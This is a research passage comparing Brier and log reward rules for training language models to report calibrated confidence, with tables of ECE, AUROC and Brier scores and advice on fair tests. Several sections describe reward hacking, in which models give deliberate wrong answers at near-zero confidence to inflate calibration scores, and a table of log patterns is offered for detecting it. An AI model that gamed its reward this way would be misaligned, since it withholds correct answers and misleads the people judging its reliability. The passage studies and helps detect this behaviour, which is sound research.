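Neither loss is consistently better. They perform almost equally on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the log loss has a lower ECE than the Brier loss after training on HotpotQA but a higher ECE after training on mathematics. If either rule had a large inherent advantage for calibration, that advantage should have appeared in this comparison, which isn't affected by the weight of a correctness reward or by confidence reward hacking.

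### Brier, log and hybrid at safe weights

A log reward at weight 1 is at a disadvantage because it rewards the model for giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues also ran it at the safe weight of 0.188, alongside the Brier reward at weight 1 and the Brier-log hybrid. The next table gives calibration results for Qwen 2.5 (3B) on three of the datasets they used to train it, and for Qwen 3 (4B) on one of those three. A negative bias means overconfidence.

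| Model and dataset | Reward | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | Brier, k = 1 | 0.047 | 0.656 | 0.224 | +0.008 |
| | Log, k = 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.238 | +0.053 |
| | Hybrid | 0.027 | 0.630 | 0.185 | +0.027 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | Brier, k = 1 | 0.123 | 0.579 | 0.236 | −0.123 |
| | Log, k = 0.188 | 0.149 | 0.546 | 0.246 | −0.149 |
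| | Hybrid | 0.108 | 0.610 | 0.231 | −0.108 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA-Modified | Brier, k = 1 | 0.064 | 0.747 | 0.204 | −0.061 |
| | Log, k = 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.708 | 0.226 | −0.103 |
| | Hybrid | 0.050 | 0.744 | 0.201 | −0.046 |
| Qwen 3, HotpotQA-Modified | Brier, k = 1 | 0.152 | 0.784 | 0.211 | −0.152 |
| | Log, k = 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.744 | 0.223 | −0.147 |
| | Hybrid | 0.177 | 0.787 | 0.215 | −0.177 |

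Brier beats the safe log reward on every measure with Qwen 2.5. With Qwen 3, the log reward has a slightly better ECE but a clearly worse AUROC. The Brier score as a metric favours a model trained on it, but AUROC does not, and it is also higher for the Brier-trained models. The likely cause is the log reward's low weight of 0.188, which gives it less than half the Brier reward's curvature in the middle of the scale, where much of the confidence on these datasets should fall.

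The hybrid's low Brier score on DeepMath comes mostly from its low accuracy (26%, against 41% for the Brier run), because correctness is easier to predict when most answers are wrong. A model that always stated its own accuracy a as its confidence would have a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.194 at the hybrid's accuracy and 0.241 at the Brier run's. The hybrid's actual score is 0.009 lower than this constant-confidence score, and the Brier run's is 0.018 lower.

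The hybrid reward also can't be counted on to produce a cautious model. Tan and colleagues report that overconfidence falls towards the underconfident end of their ordering of rewards, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath. But for Qwen 3 on HotpotQA-Modified, the hybrid run was more overconfident than the Brier run. The ordering is clear between the correctness-only reward and the Brier reward, but much less reliable after that.

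### A low ECE can hide large errors

On BigMath, the mathematics dataset on which the 3-billion-parameter model did best, the Brier reward gave an overall ECE of 0.024. The average confidence in each difficulty group, calculated by subtracting the calibration bias from the accuracy, looks much less impressive.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
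| Log, k = 0.188 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Hybrid | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy under these four rewards | about 0.95 | about 0.75 | about 0.32 |

With the Brier reward, the model understates its chances of being right by 9 points on easy questions and overstates them by 19 points on hard ones. These errors cancel in the overall figure, so it doesn't show how overconfident the model would be for someone who used it only on hard problems.

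This does not mean that training failed, because the difficulty groups come from another model's success rates, and a model that cannot fully recognise a hard question does best by moving its confidence towards the average. The table shows how much of the difference in difficulty each model's confidence reflects. From easy to hard questions, accuracy falls by about 63 points, while average confidence falls by 20 points with the safe log reward, 36 with Brier and 37 with the hybrid.

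### The weight matters more than the rule

The safe weights make the two rules comparable in their incentive to answer honestly, but not in how hard they push on the confidence. The HotpotQA runs by Tan and colleagues show the effect of that push best, because accuracy stayed between 64.4% and 65.7% under every reward that included points for correct answers. The next table sorts these rewards by their curvature at q = 0.8, calculated from the formulas. Most of the trained models stated an average confidence between 0.72 and 0.81.

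| Reward | Curvature at 0.8 | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, k = 1 | 6.25 | 0.078 | 0.642 | 0.219 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 5.00 | 0.108 | 0.610 | 0.231 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 4.00 | 0.106 | 0.592 | 0.229 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 3.72 | 0.109 | 0.616 | 0.229 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2.72 | 0.118 | 0.605 | 0.231 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 2.00 | 0.123 | 0.579 | 0.236 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 1.44 | 0.156 | 0.585 | 0.245 |
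| Log, k = 0.188 | 1.18 | 0.149 | 0.546 | 0.246 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.94 | 0.132 | 0.573 | 0.239 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.21 | 0.331 | 0.527 | 0.333 |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.335 | 0.510 | 0.336 |

Calibration improves almost steadily as curvature increases, and the log reward ranks at the top or near the bottom depending on its weight. At weight 1 it beats the Brier reward at the same weight, the opposite of what Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

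Every reward here except the last has the same best report, q = p, so the runs probably differ in how close they got to it. The model began reinforcement learning with an average confidence of 0.90 at 44% accuracy, and all eleven runs were still overconfident after 500 updates. A constant report of about 0.65 would have had a Brier score of about 0.228, and only the log reward at weight 1 did better. Longer training might narrow the differences between the rewards considerably.

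The pattern is less clear on the other datasets. On HotpotQA-Modified, Overconfidence-4 had an ECE of 0.022, while the closely related Overconfidence-1 had 0.118. The formulas give no reason to expect such a gap, which suggests that ECE can differ by several hundredths between two runs for no systematic reason. The 0.04 gap between Brier and log in the runs by Damani and colleagues could easily have arisen the same way.

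A stronger incentive for calibration also brings back the problem of unsafe weights. On HotpotQA-Modified, the log reward at weight 1 gave an AUROC of 0.97, far above any safe reward, and an ECE of 0.024, close to the best safe reward, but accuracy was only 9.5%. Deliberate errors given with near-zero confidence are very easy to tell apart from right answers, so partial hacking improves AUROC as well as ECE.

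### Runs with a single rule

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only with a clipped log reward, applied to the confidence while the answer stayed fixed. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this training lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

They compared this with other ways of obtaining a confidence. The best of those that need no training, sampling several answers and measuring their agreement, had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. The 95% intervals for the probe and the log-trained model overlap for ECE but not for AUROC, so the log reward's advantage over the probe is in ranking answers.

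The gains carried over unevenly to other tasks. On MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the ECE of the model trained on TriviaQA fell from 0.448 to 0.115, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, ECE stayed at about 0.29 while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

For questions with several correct answers, they trained a separate model on the QAMPARI dataset. Its ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 in their main comparison, but a later comparison lists 0.106 for what appears to be the same model and test. The model trained on single-answer questions reached an ECE of 0.178 on this task, which means much of what it had learned transferred.

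Comparing these results with RLCR's is not a sound way to rank the two rules, as the next table shows. The table lists results before and after training for eight models, with the log reward on TriviaQA and with RLCR's Brier-based reward on HotpotQA.

| Rule and dataset | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, TriviaQA | Llama 3, 8B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
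| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| | Gemma 2, 9B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Brier, HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| | OLMo 2, 7B | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| | Qwen 3, 8B | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Across models trained with the same rule on the same dataset, the final ECE ranges from 0.02 to 0.15 for log and from 0.03 to 0.23 for Brier. The choice of model affects ECE far more than the choice of rule does in any of the direct comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which rule does better also depends on the metric, since the Brier run has the better ECE and the log run has the better AUROC.

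The tasks differ too. TriviaQA tests facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, and a missing fact may be easier to detect than a misread paragraph. The log runs used PPO and an 11-point scale and kept the answers fixed, while the Brier runs used GRPO and decimals and trained the whole response. The graders also applied different standards. Any of these differences could account for the gap in AUROC.

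Wang's team compared two methods on the same model and benchmarks, which avoids some of these problems, but the methods still trained different parts of the response.

### How the test itself changes the result

Changing the prompt at test time can also change a trained model's measured calibration. When Damani and colleagues told their RLCR model to skip the passage analysing its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, a larger change than the difference between the Brier and log rewards. Accuracy barely changed, and the responses were less than half as long.

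Their model with a supervised warm-up on mathematics shows the same sensitivity in accuracy, which was only 43.8% on other kinds of question. The team read its responses and found that it often reached the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so much of the apparent forgetting was a formatting error.

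The base model's accuracy can also vary widely with the output format. Tan and colleagues tested the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with two formats. It answered 44.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly with the first format and 4.8% with the second, but on BigMath it scored 25.3% with the first and 56.4% with the second. Part of a large improvement "over the base model" can therefore come from following the format better.

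Both teams reduce this problem by asking the model again when a script can't read its answer or confidence. That is sensible for measuring what a model knows, but a developer who will deploy the model without a second request should also report results without one.

### A fair test of the two rules

A fair comparison should use the same starting model, questions, grader, prompt, confidence scale and number of updates for both rules. It should also use the same clipping limit, which does not harm the Brier reward, and compute advantages the same way, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each rule, with the same number of attempts, because a rate that suits one rule's reward may be too high for the other's.

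The weight is the hardest setting to equalise, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the test. A test to find the better training recipe should give each rule its largest safe weight. With a clipping limit of 0.01, that is 1 for Brier and 0.22 for log. A test of whether the rule's shape matters should match the curvature at a confidence typical of the task. At q = 0.8, a log weight of 0.22 has the same curvature as a Brier weight of 0.69, and both are safe. Running two or three weights per rule is better still, because a single weight can easily mislead, as the HotpotQA results show.

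An experiment that trains only the confidence tokens, on a fixed set of answers, takes less compute and has fewer confounds. Accuracy is identical for both rules, the model can't gain reward under either rule by making deliberate errors, and every test answer gives a paired comparison. But the result applies only to this kind of training and doesn't show how the rules affect learning to answer.

Repeated runs are essential. Suppose the ECE of repeated runs has a standard deviation s, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs needed for each rule is roughly

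$$n \approx 16\,\Big(\frac{s}{d}\Big)^2.$$

Detecting a difference of 0.04 therefore takes four runs per rule if s is 0.02 and nine if s is 0.03. This requires a lot of computing time. Tan and colleagues needed between 20 hours and three days for each run of their smallest model, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues needed seven days per run. Computing intervals by resampling test questions takes much less time, but those intervals measure only the uncertainty of the test, not the variation between training runs.

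The test results should include accuracy at each level of difficulty and the share of questions the model declined. To measure the share declined, Tan and colleagues had two other language models each sort the responses into genuine attempts, claims that the question was unanswerable, and other refusals. A script can check this roughly by counting wrong answers with stated confidence below 0.05. Some of those will be honest guesses, so the thing to track is how the count changes during training.

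A fair comparison needs both the Brier score and the log score, because a model with limited capacity or training time will fit the rule it was trained on. Tan and colleagues report the Brier score and RLCR's average reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, but no log score. Two of their measures therefore reflect the Brier-trained model's objective, and none reflects the log-trained model's. The log score needs the same clipping limit for every model, because without clipping, a single wrong answer given with confidence 1 makes the average infinite.

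If the models differ in accuracy, each model's score should be compared with the score it would get by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. Accuracy minus the Brier score is also a useful single measure because it penalises hacking. On HotpotQA-Modified, it was 0.213 for the Brier reward at weight 1, 0.192 for the log reward at weight 0.188, and 0.054 for the log reward at weight 1, although the last had the best ECE of the three.

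The test sets should also vary in difficulty. On CommonsenseQA, where all the models trained by Damani and colleagues are right about 90% of the time, the correctness-trained model looks well calibrated. This is because it outputs confidences of 85% to 100% on every dataset, and its accuracy on this one falls in that range.

### What ten-bin ECE misses near certainty

The strongest argument for the log rule is that it trains a model to distinguish 0.99 confidence from 0.999. ECE with ten equal-width bins cannot show whether this training worked, because both values fall into the top bin.

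Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. Half come from a group that is right 99% of the time and half from a group that is right 99.9% of the time, so the first group has 50 errors and the second has 5. One version of the model states the correct probability for each group. Another swaps the two, stating 0.999 for the less reliable answers and 0.99 for the more reliable ones.

| Measure | Correct reports | Swapped reports |
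|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0 |
| Mean Brier penalty | 0.00545 | 0.00553 |
| Mean log penalty | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.29 |

In both versions, the average confidence and the accuracy in the top bin are 0.9945, so ECE is exactly zero. The swap raises the Brier penalty by 1.5% and the log penalty by 33%. It also changes AUROC, but AUROC would not change if a model stated 0.9999 and 0.999 in place of 0.999 and 0.99, since the order would still be right.

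A better check lists the stated values above 0.9 separately, with the number of answers and errors at each, but it needs a large test set. If a model states 0.999 for 100 answers whose true success rate is only 99%, there is a 37% chance that all of them are right and the overstatement goes unnoticed. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability at the 95% confidence level takes about 300 answers without an error, and supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000. A test of 1,000 questions, with only some of the answers in the top range, is too small to show whether the log rule has delivered its main benefit.

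### Signs of failure in the training logs

During training, a developer can catch most of the failures described so far if the script records the correctness and calibration rewards separately, because their sum can rise while the model gives up on more and more questions.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Calibration reward rises, correctness reward falls | The model answers wrongly on purpose |
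| More wrong answers stated near 0, mostly on hard questions | Selective hacking, even if overall accuracy is rising |
| More reports at exactly 0 or 1 | Division by the group's standard deviation, or a reward floor |
| Every rollout on a question states the same number | Too little exploration for the confidence to improve |
| Average Brier reward stays near −a(1 − a), where a is accuracy | The model has learned its average accuracy and little else |
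| More confidences that the script cannot read | A format penalty that is too small, or responses cut off at the length limit |
| The limit on gradient size applies to most updates | Large errors have less influence than the reward intends |

In the successful RLCR run on HotpotQA, both parts of the reward rose smoothly, and responses gradually became longer as the model wrote more about its uncertainty. A sudden drop in length is a good reason to stop and read some samples, because the model may have started writing empty answers, as happened when the same team trained a model with the Brier reward alone.

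Comparing a run's score with −a(1 − a) reveals a failure that ECE doesn't show. The masked run by Damani and colleagues, which trained only the analysis and the confidence, had a respectable ECE of 0.08. But its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had given its accuracy, 0.62, as its confidence after every answer.

The cap on the gradient norm matters most in runs that use a log reward. Tan and colleagues set theirs at 0.1. If such a cap applies to nearly every update, the run tests a weakened version of the log rule.
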